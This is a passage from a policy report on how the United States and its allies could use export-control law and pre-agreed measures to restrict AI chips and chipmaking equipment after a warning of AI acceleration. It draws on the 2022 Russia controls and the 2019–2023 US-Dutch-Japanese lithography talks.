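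CSIS pointed to Article 4 of the EU dual-use regulation, the catch-all for weapons of mass destruction, under which the Dutch cabinet could require export licences and presume denial without a vote in The Hague or Brussels. ASML expected that parliament would have to pass a law. The government instead relied on Article 9, which allows controls on public security grounds, and issued a ministerial regulation under its Strategic Goods Decree of 2008. It did not need a vote or have to link each machine to a nuclear or missile programme. That precedent would be useful after a warning of AI acceleration, which would not establish such a link.

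The Dutch government announced its control on additional immersion scanners on 6 September 2024 and applied it the next day. It announced another set of controls, mostly on measuring and testing equipment, on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters 76 days, until 1 April. Neither interval includes the technical drafting or the months of diplomacy that may come before an announcement.

Dutch controls apply to all destinations outside the EU, and officials judge each application on its merits. According to JD Supra, the government's three aims are to prevent unwanted uses such as military ones, avoid strategic dependence, and keep the country's technological lead. A minister who wanted to block all sales to China would have to refuse each application individually, with reasons that could survive a legal challenge. The Netherlands also has no equivalent of the American Entity List.

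Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's lenses, has the same EU powers, plus a national law that allows restrictions to protect essential security interests or prevent disturbances to its foreign relations. In July 2024, it used its national rules to add some chipmaking equipment to its export control list. But German officials told CSIS that restrictions aimed at one country would have to be EU sanctions, which need the agreement of all 27 member governments.

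### Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which covers technology in Article 25 and goods in Article 48. The economy ministry, METI, can add items on its own initiative when their export would threaten "the maintenance of international peace and security". In 2023, METI took about four months from announcing new equipment controls to enforcing them. Part of that time was for public comment, which normally lasts at least 30 days, but Japanese law lets ministries skip it in urgent cases.

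Japanese controls have limited reach abroad. After Japan restricted chemical exports to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries there, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal, though an American-style foreign direct product rule might have covered it. Reuters reported in 2023 that METI would not apply a presumption of denial to the new equipment controls.

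Until August 2024, Article 19 of South Korea's Foreign Trade Act let the trade and industry ministry control only items from the four international regimes. The legislature then added "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which potentially covers lists agreed by a smaller group. The ministry had not used the new power for advanced chip technology by March 2025, so nobody knows how quickly it could act. The wording also suggests that Seoul needs a group to align with, so a joint allied statement with a technical annex would probably help supply the legal basis.

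Korea can also restrict exports of know-how under a law that requires companies to get government approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies". The ministry has often used this law to block transfers to China just to protect Korean competitiveness, so it would not have to make a security case.

Taiwan belongs to none of the four regimes but copies much of the EU's dual-use list. Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act of 1993 lets the economic affairs ministry list goods and buyers, and its trade office runs the system. Taiwan can single out countries, which Dutch export rules do not allow. As of March 2025, its special restrictions on China covered 12 categories of chipmaking equipment. In June 2025, it added SMIC and Huawei, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to its list of restricted buyers.

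Taiwan's export law does not control services, which leaves a gap for remote engineering work. According to a Taiwanese research institute whose findings CSIS summarises, the Chinese company Bitmain employed engineers who worked remotely from Taiwan. It used their expertise, TSMC's factories and a Taiwanese packaging firm to design and build controlled AI chips.

In Britain the business and trade secretary can add goods to the control list by order under the Export Control Act 2002. By convention, ministers leave 21 days between laying the order before Parliament and bringing it into force, but they can skip this wait in an emergency. Britain used its own list in April 2024 to control some semiconductor and quantum technology that the regimes had not covered. Wolf noted in evidence to Parliament in 2022 that Britain could also control unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were for military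 use in a country of concern, but had little or no power to restrict named buyers except through sanctions.

Companies sometimes stop exports before a government restricts them. Arm, a British processor designer, reportedly stopped exporting some advanced designs to China because it expected the government to refuse licences.

### Whether a warning meets the legal tests

Export laws deal with the harm that particular goods could do in particular hands, so a warning about the pace of AI research is not enough to justify controls. A government must also find that the goods would help a foreign buyer gain capabilities that threaten national security.

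American law most easily supports controls based on a warning that a rival's armed forces could soon gain much stronger AI, because it accepts foreign policy as a ground and covers military programmes in general. The grounds of "public security" in Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation and "international peace and security" in Japanese law are also broad enough. The catch-all clauses are much narrower, because they require a link to weapons of mass destruction, an embargoed military or something similar.

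The United States has interpreted weapons-related grounds for export controls broadly before. In 2022 it justified its chip controls partly by China's use of supercomputers to develop nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which journalists confirmed from Chinese procurement documents. US officials went further and decided that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could itself count as support for weapons of mass destruction. None of the allies in CSIS's 2025 survey had adopted that interpretation. A warning about AI research would give them little new reason to do so unless it came with evidence about weapons.

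The legal grounds for export controls are least suited to the fear that AI could escape human control wherever it is developed. That danger involves no military end user, and it could arise in California as easily as in Shenzhen. A minister could still argue that it concerns public security, but a court would probably ask why the government restricted foreign buyers but not the same activity at home. The domestic limits that allies might demand for political reasons would therefore also strengthen the legal case.

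The Netherlands offers a model for the evidence and reasoning that a licence decision needs. In 2019 American officials reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on what China could gain from ASML's technology. The Dutch defence ministry then made its own assessment. An internal memo of October 2020 concluded that continued exports would increase the chance of a NATO member having to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo explained how ASML's machines contribute to chips, how those chips contribute to weapons, and how those weapons affect Dutch security.

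A file for an acceleration warning would need to make similar connections. METR's work and the British AI Security Institute's finding could support the claim that research has sped up. Showing that AI chips contribute to this is straightforward. The case for lithography machines is harder to make, because a machine delivered today may not affect AI research for years, and an exporter could fairly ask why an urgent warning justified stopping the delivery. For these machines, the file would also need evidence about the buyer, such as procurement records or military research contracts. Each government should also prepare an unclassified summary, because a company that loses a licence may challenge the reasons.

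### What would need new law

All these governments could probably control more chips and machines under existing powers, although the South Korean route is untested. The gaps are in their powers to restrict named companies. EU states would need sanctions or new legislation to do this. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan already keep lists of buyers, but as of March 2025 the Japanese list covered only weapons programmes and certain military uses, and the Korean one followed UN sanctions.

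Most allies would also need new powers to control goods solely because they are used in AI development, or to stop their citizens from helping a foreign chip factory. No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Even the United States' authority to control the rental of chips or models over a network is uncertain, and a bill in Congress would supply it.

A government that issued the warning and promised its allies to restrain its own AI developers would need a statute other than its export control law. The United States would probably have to pass a new one, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers only exports and a few activities of Americans, such as work on nuclear devices or for foreign intelligence services.

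The table gives the time from a finished draft to legal force. The times for South Korea and Taiwan are estimates without a direct precedent.

| State | Instrument | Decision-maker | Minimum time | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rule or company letter under the 2018 Act | Commerce secretary, after consulting other departments | Same day | Lost staff; lawsuits over novel uses |
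| EU, common list | Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | About five months in 2025; weeks if both waive objections | National authorities can grant every licence |
| EU, sanctions | Council decision | All 27 governments | Days | A single veto |
| Netherlands | Ministerial regulation under Article 9 | Foreign trade minister | One day | No list of restricted buyers; case-by-case licences |
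| Japan | Order under the 1949 Act | METI | Days for listed goods; about four months for new ones in 2023 | Production can move abroad |
| South Korea | Notice under Article 19 | Trade and industry minister | Weeks | Probably needs an allied list to follow |
| Taiwan | Lists under Article 13 | Economic affairs ministry | Days to weeks | No control on services |
| United Kingdom | Order under the 2002 Act | Business and trade secretary | Days in an emergency; usually 21 | Little power over named buyers outside sanctions |

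## Agreeing on measures before the crisis: the Russia controls of 2022

Governments can use fast legal powers only once they know what they want to restrict, as more than thirty did in February 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the United States cut off most exports of advanced technology to Russia the same day. The European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea announced their own restrictions within a week. Officials had settled most of the contents of these controls before the invasion, so the case is the best available model for allies that want measures ready before a warning of AI acceleration.

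### How the allies prepared

The preparation began as routine diplomacy in June 2021, when the United States and the EU launched a Trade and Technology Council and gave export controls to one of its ten working groups, as Takayama recounts in *International Alignments for the Export Controls on Russia* (2022). The council first met in Pittsburgh that September. Thea Kendler, the assistant commerce secretary in charge of export controls when the war began, described in her *Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) how officials in the group compared planned laws, risk assessments and licensing practice, and looked for common approaches to sensitive dual-use technologies. In October they held an online meeting with companies, which told them that the reach of American rules into Europe discouraged European firms from working with American ones. That complaint later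 shaped the main concession the United States offered its allies.

None of this work was about Russia in particular, but because of it, the people who would have to write matching rules already knew one another and one another's laws. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the European Commission, said the response would not have been as fast or as smooth without the council. He was praising his own institution, but events in Asia partly support his claim. Takayama notes that the Indo-Pacific had no comparable body for coordinating export controls. Japan's full ban took effect almost three weeks after the EU's, and South Korea was not on the first list of countries exempt from the new American rules. Differences in law and politics probably explain part of the gap.

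European leaders issued a public warning in December 2021, and on 24 January 2022 their ministers repeated that further military aggression against Ukraine would have "massive consequences and severe costs". The preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022) refers to that warning. Global Sanctions' *EU Council statement re sanctions on Russia* (2022) shows that the ministers also promised sector-wide measures coordinated with partners. Washington made a similar announcement. In these warnings, the allies did not say which goods they would ban. Meanwhile, European Commission officials were running simulations, including one of a full embargo, and identifying goods for which Russia depended on the G7 countries.

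The American text was probably in draft well before the invasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control arm, issued the rule as *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022). Its docket number, 220215-0048, appears to begin with a date, 15 February 2022. This reading is likely right, because the bureau gave a rule of 4 March a number beginning 220304. If so, officials opened the file nine days before Russian troops crossed the border.

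Kendler and colleagues from the Treasury travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin in February. Her deputy, Matthew Borman, spent the following week in Brussels settling the remaining issues. Talks with Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand took place remotely. The European meetings often ran for six hours, as Boak reported in *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine* (2022). European officials resisted some of the bans because their companies stood to lose several billion dollars a year in Russian sales. When talks stalled, the American negotiators put Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, on the phone. She told her counterparts that they would not want to be holdouts once the bodies started coming out of Ukraine.

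By Boak's account, every government in the talks had agreed before the invasion. Raimondo attributed the speed of the agreement to the threat of an imminent attack. The allies therefore needed to believe that war was coming in order to agree on export controls, but they did not need it to have started.

Unlike the export controls, the freeze on the Russian central bank's foreign assets was not agreed in advance. American officials feared that Russia would move its money, so they proposed the freeze to the Europeans only after the bombing had begun. The Europeans agreed almost immediately. Governments could agree on a freeze in days partly because it is a simple instruction to a small number of financial institutions. An export ban takes longer because officials must write lists of goods, exceptions and licensing rules. AI measures differ in a similar way. Governments could wait for an emergency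 to cut off access to models or rented chips, since this involves only a few companies, but they need to prepare the technical lists for controls on machines and components beforehand.

### From the invasion to a coalition of 34

The allies first had to decide how to respond to a smaller step. On 21 and 22 February, Russia recognised two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent and sent troops there. Britain imposed sanctions on five banks and three individuals, Australia announced what it called a first phase of sanctions, and the EU targeted the 351 members of the Russian parliament who had voted for recognition, according to WorldECR's *World ramps up sanctions as Putin's onslaught on Ukraine begins* (2022). Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, said he was holding further sanctions ready in case the situation escalated. MPs from both sides complained that his response fell short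 of his earlier warnings.

The full invasion removed the uncertainty, and most of the export controls followed within days.

| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 February | The US rule takes effect and exempts 32 countries; EU leaders agree on further sanctions, including export controls |
| 25 February | The EU adopts its regulation, which applies from the next day |
| 26 February | Japan's cabinet approves an export ban and tightens licensing in the meantime |
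| 28 February | Britain lays its regulations before Parliament; South Korea decides to restrict listed goods |
| 1 March | The British ban takes effect |
| 2 March | The United States extends its controls to Belarus |
| 4 March | The United States exempts South Korea |
| 11 March | Japan adopts the order that puts its ban into law |
| 18 March | The Japanese ban takes effect |
| 30 March | Kendler reports a coalition of 34 countries, including the United States |
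| 8 April | Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein bring the total to 38 |

The American rule required a licence for everything in seven of the ten categories of the Commerce Control List, from electronics and computers to marine and aerospace equipment. It also created two foreign direct product rules, one for goods bound for Russia and one for goods that would reach its military. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved 45 Russian organisations from a narrower military list to the Entity List and added two new organisations.

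The European Council's *Conclusions* (2022) record that EU leaders agreed on the package on the evening of 24 February. Ministers passed the regulation the next day, amending one that the EU had adopted in July 2014 after Russia seized Crimea. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, dates the ban from 26 February.

Britain also amended existing sanctions. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 3) Regulations* (2022) says that ministers had no legal duty to consult anyone and did not. It gives 28 February as the starting date, but the regulations, as published by the UK Government, give 1 March.

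Japan took longer because its ban needed a cabinet order. The cabinet approved measures in principle on 26 February and on three days in early March, according to METI's announcement of the ban, *ウクライナ情勢に関する外国為替及び外国貿易法に基づく措置を実施します* (2022). It adopted the order on 11 March. In the meantime METI acted under its existing powers, issuing a notice on 26 February that withdrew bulk licences for Russia, changed the documents exporters had to supply and sent most applications to the ministry's head office. The government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, had gone further two days earlier, when it suspended all its licences for Russia with immediate effect and promised to review the decision daily.

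Some deliveries continued after the bans took effect. The American foreign direct product rules let some goods already on their way by 26 March still be delivered. The EU allowed exporters with pre-invasion contracts to apply until 1 May for permission to deliver dual-use goods to civilian buyers. It also let companies carry out existing contracts for oil-refining equipment until 27 May. These concessions made the bans easier for exporters to accept and gave Russian civilian buyers up to three months of further supply. Allies that took the same approach to AI chips would have to decide whether a large order signed before the warning should go through.

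### How the partner exemption worked

The American foreign direct product rules could have caused a serious quarrel, because they applied to goods made in Germany or Japan whether or not those countries' governments agreed. The partner exemption released a country from the rules if it adopted similar controls.

The United States first imposed its licence requirement on foreign-made goods worldwide, then exempted countries whose governments committed to "substantially similar" controls under their own law. The Commerce Department added these countries to a published list, and goods made there no longer needed an American licence under the two new rules. Exporters there could also leave out some less sensitive American components when calculating the American share of a product. The department could grant the exemption in full or only for certain goods. American goods passing through these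 countries still needed an American licence.

From 24 February, a South Korean manufacturer that used American machines to make a controlled chip needed a US licence for a new sale to Russia, which the Commerce Department would normally refuse. After 4 March, South Korea regulated the same sale instead. This made the sale no easier, provided that South Korea kept its promise, but the manufacturer now dealt with its own ministry in its own language, and Korean officials no longer had to watch another state regulate their industry.

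All 27 EU members had the exemption on the first day, as did Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The White House said these governments had already communicated plans for parallel action. South Korea was probably left out because it committed late. It had imposed no sanctions on Russia in 2014, and President Moon Jae-in announced only on 24 February that his country would join this time. Four days later his government decided to restrict exports of goods listed by the international control regimes, and said it would consider semiconductors and other items that Washington had added.

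The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition to the List of Countries Excluded From Certain License Requirements* (2022) gave South Korea a full exemption from 4 March, citing its commitment to similar controls. A separate notice from the Bureau confirms the date. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on the Republic of Korea's Partnership on Export Controls*, the Korean industry minister cited the exemption as evidence of a reciprocal partnership. The exemption gave him a benefit to show Korean exporters in return for the controls.

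The exemption also reduced the United States' licensing work. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 2,000 additional licence applications a year under the foreign direct product rule for Russia, compared with 350 under the new controls on listed goods, and each exempt country took on some of that work. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Swanson (2022), in *U.S. Casts a Global Net to Stop Shipments to Russia*, that allied governments would also actively enforce the controls, sparing the United States from trying to enforce its own rules abroad.

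The EU also set up a list of "partner countries", though the list did much less. At first it contained only the United States. National authorities could consider licences for civilian goods going to Russian subsidiaries of companies from a listed country, and the Commission could exchange information with that country's government.

Because the exemption depended on a promise, neither country's new rules covered some goods at first. Japanese products were free of the new American rules from 24 February, while Japan's own ban began on 18 March. For those 22 days Japan could apply stricter licensing to goods already on its control list, but it had not yet banned the general-purpose goods it was about to add. The gap did little harm in a war that has lasted for years, but it would do more if a rival used it to bring in a last shipment of advanced chips. Allies could close it by starting the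 exemption when the partner's own rule takes effect, or by requiring the partner to suspend existing licences on the first day.

### A common policy of denial

Before 2022, each ally decided for itself whether to license exports to Russia. Wolf, the former US export control official, called this standard "national discretion" in evidence that CSET published, and he praised the allies for replacing it with a common policy of denial. The United States had already presumed denial for most listed goods because Russia had used chemical weapons against its own citizens. In February 2022, the United States moved to a policy of denial, and its 33 partners did the same.

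The allies also agreed to control goods that only the United States had restricted before. American officials identified 52 entries on their own list that mattered to Russia's defence, aerospace and aviation sectors, and the partners adopted them. Wolf adds that European authorities took the lead in controlling some other items.

Even this policy had exceptions. US officials could still decide case by case on exports for flight and maritime safety, humanitarian needs, government cooperation in space and certain Western-owned businesses in Russia. They allowed no such review under the foreign direct product rule for military buyers. The EU wrote its policy as a prohibition but exempted some civilian exports, including those for medical purposes, software updates and ordinary consumer devices.

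The EU regulation has a useful procedure for keeping the decisions of 27 licensing authorities consistent. If one authority has refused a sale, another must consult it before approving an essentially identical one. The second authority can still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the other governments and the Commission. Wolf wanted allies to harmonise their decisions more formally, without returning to the Cold War system in which Western governments needed each other's approval for sensitive exports. The EU procedure comes close to what he had in mind, and allies could agree to extend it to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

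The legal basis for the Russia controls would be harder to copy. The EU could ban exports to Russia because all its governments supported sanctions. If they did not all agree after a warning of AI acceleration, national authorities would have to go back to licensing exports case by case.

### What the controls achieved

President Biden said that the allies would cut off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports. The White House valued the affected key inputs at more than $50 billion. The United States could not have cut off nearly as much by restricting only its own trade, since it supplied about 5% of Russia's total imports. The coalition as a whole supplied roughly half.

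The first results looked impressive. According to Kendler, the value of US exports of the newly controlled goods had fallen 99% by 30 March from the same period a year earlier. A senior Commission official reported that EU exports to Russia had fallen about 70%. Kendler also cited a Ukrainian government report that Russia's two main tank factories had stopped work for lack of foreign parts, and the carmaker Lada had shut down production.

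These figures do not isolate the effect of the law. More than 300 companies had stopped doing business with Russia by late March, including some that could legally have continued. Intel suspended its exports, and AMD and Nvidia reportedly did too. Takayama reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google announced an end to their cloud services there. The 99% figure also covers only direct American exports in the first five weeks of the war, and those exports were small to begin with. It would not include a chip that reached Russia through a distributor in a third country.

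Experts disagreed early on about whether sellers elsewhere were backfilling, or supplying what restricted buyers could no longer get from their old suppliers. Borman said in March 2022 that his department had found no compliance problems in Asia, and Takayama still saw no clear backfilling that June. Chinese companies seemed to fear losing American technology and Western customers. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, cautioned that officials might have found no violations only because they had been unable to track them.

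Her caution proved justified, as journalists and researchers had found allied companies' components in Russian weapons by December 2022. Wolf thought this was inevitable because most of those parts had left the factory before the controls began, and many countries with electronics distributors had imposed no restrictions. He still judged the controls extremely effective because public reports showed a significant fall in Russia's chip imports from all sources. He stressed that he based this assessment on public information and his work as a lawyer for exporters, and that only governments with classified evidence could give a proper answer.

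Governments spent the following years trying to close the gaps. In June 2024 the United States placed export controls on another 522 product codes, in a rule published on its govinfo site. That August, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* extended the foreign direct product rule for military buyers to organisations likely to divert goods to Russian arms producers and intelligence services. Commersant's *EU adopts its 16th package of economic and individual measures* reports that in 2025 the EU tightened export restrictions on 53 more organisations that supported the Russian arms industry.

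The rules of 2024 and 2025 show that diversion was still serious enough to need new law three years after the invasion, but they do not measure how much reached Russia. The coalition appears to have cut its own sales quickly but to have had far less control over Russia's total supply. About half of Russia's imports had always come from countries outside the coalition, and China was already the largest single supplier in 2021.

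A coalition on AI would start from a stronger position on chipmaking machines than the coalition on Russia did, because its members make nearly all the advanced machines, and these are hard to divert. Chips are closer to the Russian case, because smugglers already seem to be evading the current controls on a large scale.

### What an acceleration warning would lack

The Russia controls cost the allies little. The British government estimated the net cost to its businesses at £278 million a year, and dual-use goods made up 11.8% of British goods exports to Russia in 2021. Japan's ban covered about 270 items but left out cars and construction machinery, which made up most of its exports to Russia, according to Air Freight News' *Japan reveals details of chip, machine-tool ban on Russia*. The allies put off the more expensive step of cutting off Russian energy. The February package let EU countries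 keep buying oil, gas and coal, for which they paid Russia more than €13.3 billion in roughly the first three weeks of the war.

Most of the allies' AI hardware business with China is in the goods they would have to restrict, so they could not set it aside while agreeing on the rest, as they did with Russian gas. The six-hour meetings of February 2022 dealt with several billion dollars of business a year, spread across many countries and industries. Losses from restricting chipmaking equipment would fall on a handful of companies in three countries.

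Officials in 2022 also had existing legal texts to amend. The EU and Britain had sanctions dating from the seizure of Crimea, and the United States had tried out its new kind of foreign direct product rule on the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, as Gibson Dunn's *United States Responds to the Crisis in Ukraine with Additional Sanctions* (2022) explains. For AI, the allies have usable control-list entries for advanced chips and much of the equipment that makes them, but no shared text for rented computing power, model access, or the limits on domestic development that some of them might demand in return. Personal contacts also matter. By March 2022, Kendler and Borman were speaking to at least one foreign counterpart every day, but their bureau has since sharply reduced such contact.

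The allies also do not share a view of the threat. In 2022 they disagreed about how much trade to give up, but every government in the talks believed that Russian troops in Kyiv would be a disaster. After an acceleration warning, they could reasonably disagree about whether acceleration has begun and, if so, whether to fear China, the technology or the American companies that lead it.

The largest difference is who caused the emergency. Russia did what the allies had threatened to punish, and they cited its actions as the reason for the sanctions. If AI acceleration at an American company led the allies to cut off China, they would be punishing it for something it had not done. European and Asian ministers would find that much harder to defend to their parliaments than a response to an invasion.

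The Russia coalition needed dozens of governments because Russia bought many kinds of goods from many places. For AI, controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines could begin with just the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and perhaps Germany. Six governments can agree on a technical annex more easily than 34, although each has more power to undermine the agreement.

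### Whether an agreed trigger could replace the invasion

Allies could try to make up for the missing event by agreeing in advance on a threshold that would bring the prepared controls into force. The threshold could be a set level of a time horizon, of the measured increase in the pace of AI research, or of the share of research that AI systems complete without help.

A number of this kind would be easy to dispute. If the allies had set the trigger at a doubling of the earlier pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic would have met it, but a government facing large export losses would have pointed to the bottom of the range, 1.3 times. The company also holds the underlying data, and its managers would know that a high figure could lose them foreign customers or bring limits on their own work. A trigger would therefore require independent access to company records and confirmation by more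 than one body.

Even a physical event can be ambiguous. The allies had threatened to respond to "any further military aggression", but when Russian troops entered the separatist regions days before the invasion, they imposed only part of what they had prepared. AI progress will produce many such intermediate steps, and an unmistakable one may never follow. A schedule that matches measures to levels of evidence would therefore suit AI better than a single threshold. Compulsory reporting by data centres and chip sellers could start automatically at a low level of evidence, since governments can easily reverse it. Export bans would need stronger evidence and a decision by ministers.

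Publishing the trigger would also let chip buyers stockpile when they see the indicator rising. American officials kept the central bank freeze secret beforehand because Russia could have moved its money. The hypothetical rival that imports 6 units of compute a month could double its orders for three months before the controls began and gain 18 extra units, enough to replace the first three months of lost imports. Allies could publish the indicator but keep the list of measures secret, or cap monthly sales to each buyer as soon as the evidence began to build.

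No automatic mechanism existed in 2022 either. EU leaders met on the day of the invasion, ministers voted on the regulation the next day, and Japan's cabinet approved its measures the day after that. The invasion set the time for action and made refusal embarrassing. An indicator can also set the time for action if the allies bind themselves to meet within, say, 72 hours of a joint technical finding, with finished drafts ready, but it cannot make refusal embarrassing for ministers.

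The theft of a leading model by a rival state, or a destructive cyberattack using one, might move a reluctant cabinet to act, because the allies would have a date, a victim and probably a culprit. The drafts should cover these cases as well as a gradual speed-up, which is the least likely to persuade such a cabinet. The allies can negotiate before any of this happens. In February 2022 they finished the texts of the Russia controls because they believed an attack was close, so the warning state's first task would be to give its allies evidence strong enough to convince them that an AI crisis is close.

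## Negotiating when costs are uneven: the US, Dutch and Japanese talks on chipmaking equipment

When the United States asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling advanced chipmaking machines to China, it could not cite an invasion as the reason, and the companies concerned stood to lose one of their largest markets. Allies would face much the same problem after a warning of AI acceleration. The Dutch rule of September 2024 came six years after the first American request, which concerned a single machine.

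### One machine in 2019

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine worth about $150 million to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. A Commerce Department audit reportedly found that the machine had too little American content to fall under US law.

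American officials were left with persuasion. They held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials, and in June 2019 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, to stop the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. Rutte visited the White House on 18 July and received the classified intelligence report there. His government then let the usual eight-week review period pass without renewing the licence.

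Bloomberg reporters Baazil and Koc (2025) describe a harsher meeting in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"). They write that the Americans threatened to cut off US parts if the Netherlands made the wrong choice. One of these parts was a laser that only Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, could make, and without it EUV production would have stopped. Their sources are anonymous, but if the account is right, coercion as well as intelligence influenced the Dutch decision.

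The halt was easy to carry out. EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so the government needed no new rule and made no public announcement. ASML still expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 because it could keep shipping older models. The restriction has apparently held. ASML said in June 2026 that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

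### Why Washington acted alone in October 2022

Immersion DUV machines were a harder case because ASML already sold them in China and Dutch law did not require a licence for them. The American goal was public by 2021. That year, according to CSIS, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan move together toward a presumption of denial for both EUV and immersion machines. The commission wanted to limit China's output of chips at 16 nanometres and below, which it considered most useful for AI.

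The Dutch cabinet had prepared its own policy in the meantime. In December 2020 it had adopted three aims for exports of chip technology, including keeping the Dutch technological lead. Liesje Schreinemacher, the trade minister, explained the policy in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), which also mentions continuing talks with the United States, Japan and South Korea. The Dutch were therefore willing to discuss controls, but their criteria gave weight to the health of their own industry.

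The Biden administration consulted its main allies while designing its export controls, then issued them alone on 7 October 2022. CSIS gives two reasons. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so each month of further talks would have let more machines through. The administration also wanted to show allies that it would bear any costs it asked them to bear.

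The rules were meant to stop Chinese-owned factories from making advanced chips. Besides the 16-nanometre threshold for processors, they set thresholds of 18 nanometres for DRAM (short-term memory) and 128 layers for NAND (long-term storage). They also barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, wherever their employer was based. Taiwanese and South Korean companies with advanced factories in China received one-year authorisations to keep buying American equipment, which spared two other allies an immediate loss.

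The rules did not stop sales of Dutch and Japanese machines to China. The new foreign direct product rule covered certain chips but not the equipment that makes them, as Swanson (2023) explains in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*. ASML could still ship an immersion scanner from the Netherlands, although it had to stop its American employees from working with some Chinese customers.

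### How backfilling could have undone the rules

Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stayed out of markets that American companies dominated, such as machines for deposition (adding thin layers of material to a wafer) and etching (removing them). Developing a rival product could cost billions of dollars and might win only a small market share. CSIS warned that the October rules could change this calculation.

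Suppose a Japanese company could spend $3 billion to develop an etching machine that competes with American ones, in a world market worth $10 billion a year. If it won 5% of that market from its American rivals, at a profit margin of 30%, it would earn $150 million a year and need 20 years to recover its investment. Now suppose China buys 30% of these machines, the American companies have to leave China, and the Japanese company takes two-thirds of the Chinese market. Its sales there would be $2 billion a year and its profit $600 million, so it would recover its investment in five years. It could then use the machine to compete with the American companies everywhere else.

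This would have been the worst outcome for Washington, since American companies would have lost revenue and gained competitors while China's chipmaking hardly slowed. Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese also worried that foreign competitors would take their place if they left the Chinese market. Each government's controls would achieve little unless the others imposed them too. DIGITIMES Asia, a technology newspaper, reports that the three countries had supplied over 60% of China's imports of chipmaking equipment for several years.

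Lithography gave the Dutch the strongest negotiating position. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* puts ASML's share of the DUV market at 95% and argues that the American rules could not work without the company.

CSIS estimated that replacing American equipment with new products would take at least a year or two, so Washington had some time to bring in its allies. But China could buy existing Dutch and Japanese machines immediately.

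### The understanding of January 2023

Dutch ministers revealed almost nothing about the talks. On 12 December 2022 the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported that the government had agreed to restrict exports. When members of parliament demanded details, the ministers replied that conversations with partner countries were confidential and that no change of policy was under way at that moment (Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues, 2022, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). Parliament had received a closed briefing on 8 December.

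The agreement came less than six weeks after this reply. President Biden met Rutte and Fumio Kishida, the Japanese prime minister, separately in January, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, then led talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in Washington, according to *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023). The three sides reached terms on Friday 27 January. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because they still had details to settle.

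CSIS reconstructed the terms from interviews, American policy and Dutch law. Japan and the Netherlands would stop their companies from selling China the kinds of machines that American companies could no longer sell there, and would also restrict advanced lithography equipment. It was difficult to decide which lithography machines counted as advanced. EUV was already off limits, and the oldest type in use, which dates from the mid-1980s, was irrelevant to advanced chips. That left three kinds of DUV machine in between: immersion machines, which use a film of water, and two older "dry" types.

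Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the leading Chinese supplier, was already marketing both types of dry lithography machine. A ban on dry machines would have sent customers to the company and harmed the older factories that made up most of China's chip industry. CSIS therefore expected the three governments to restrict immersion machines but not dry ones, and the published rules largely matched that forecast.

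Japan and the Netherlands both feared retaliation and had companies with a lot of business in China. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) gives this as the reason the two countries kept the terms secret and each drafted its own measures instead of copying the American text. China had already filed a complaint against the American rules at the World Trade Organization in December. Rutte said his government chose to communicate "in a very limited way", and ASML said on 29 January that it did not know the terms.

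The silence let ministers deny that anything was final. On 14 February a reporter reminded Yasutoshi Nishimura, Japan's economy minister, that China had bought 33% of the Japanese equipment sold overseas in fiscal 2021. The reporter also mentioned the 1980s semiconductor agreement, which many Japanese blame for weakening their chip industry at Washington's request. According to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), the minister replied that Japan had made no decision on equipment controls. He pointed to 1.3 trillion yen of support for advanced chips and said that cooperation with the United States and Europe was the way to rebuild the industry.

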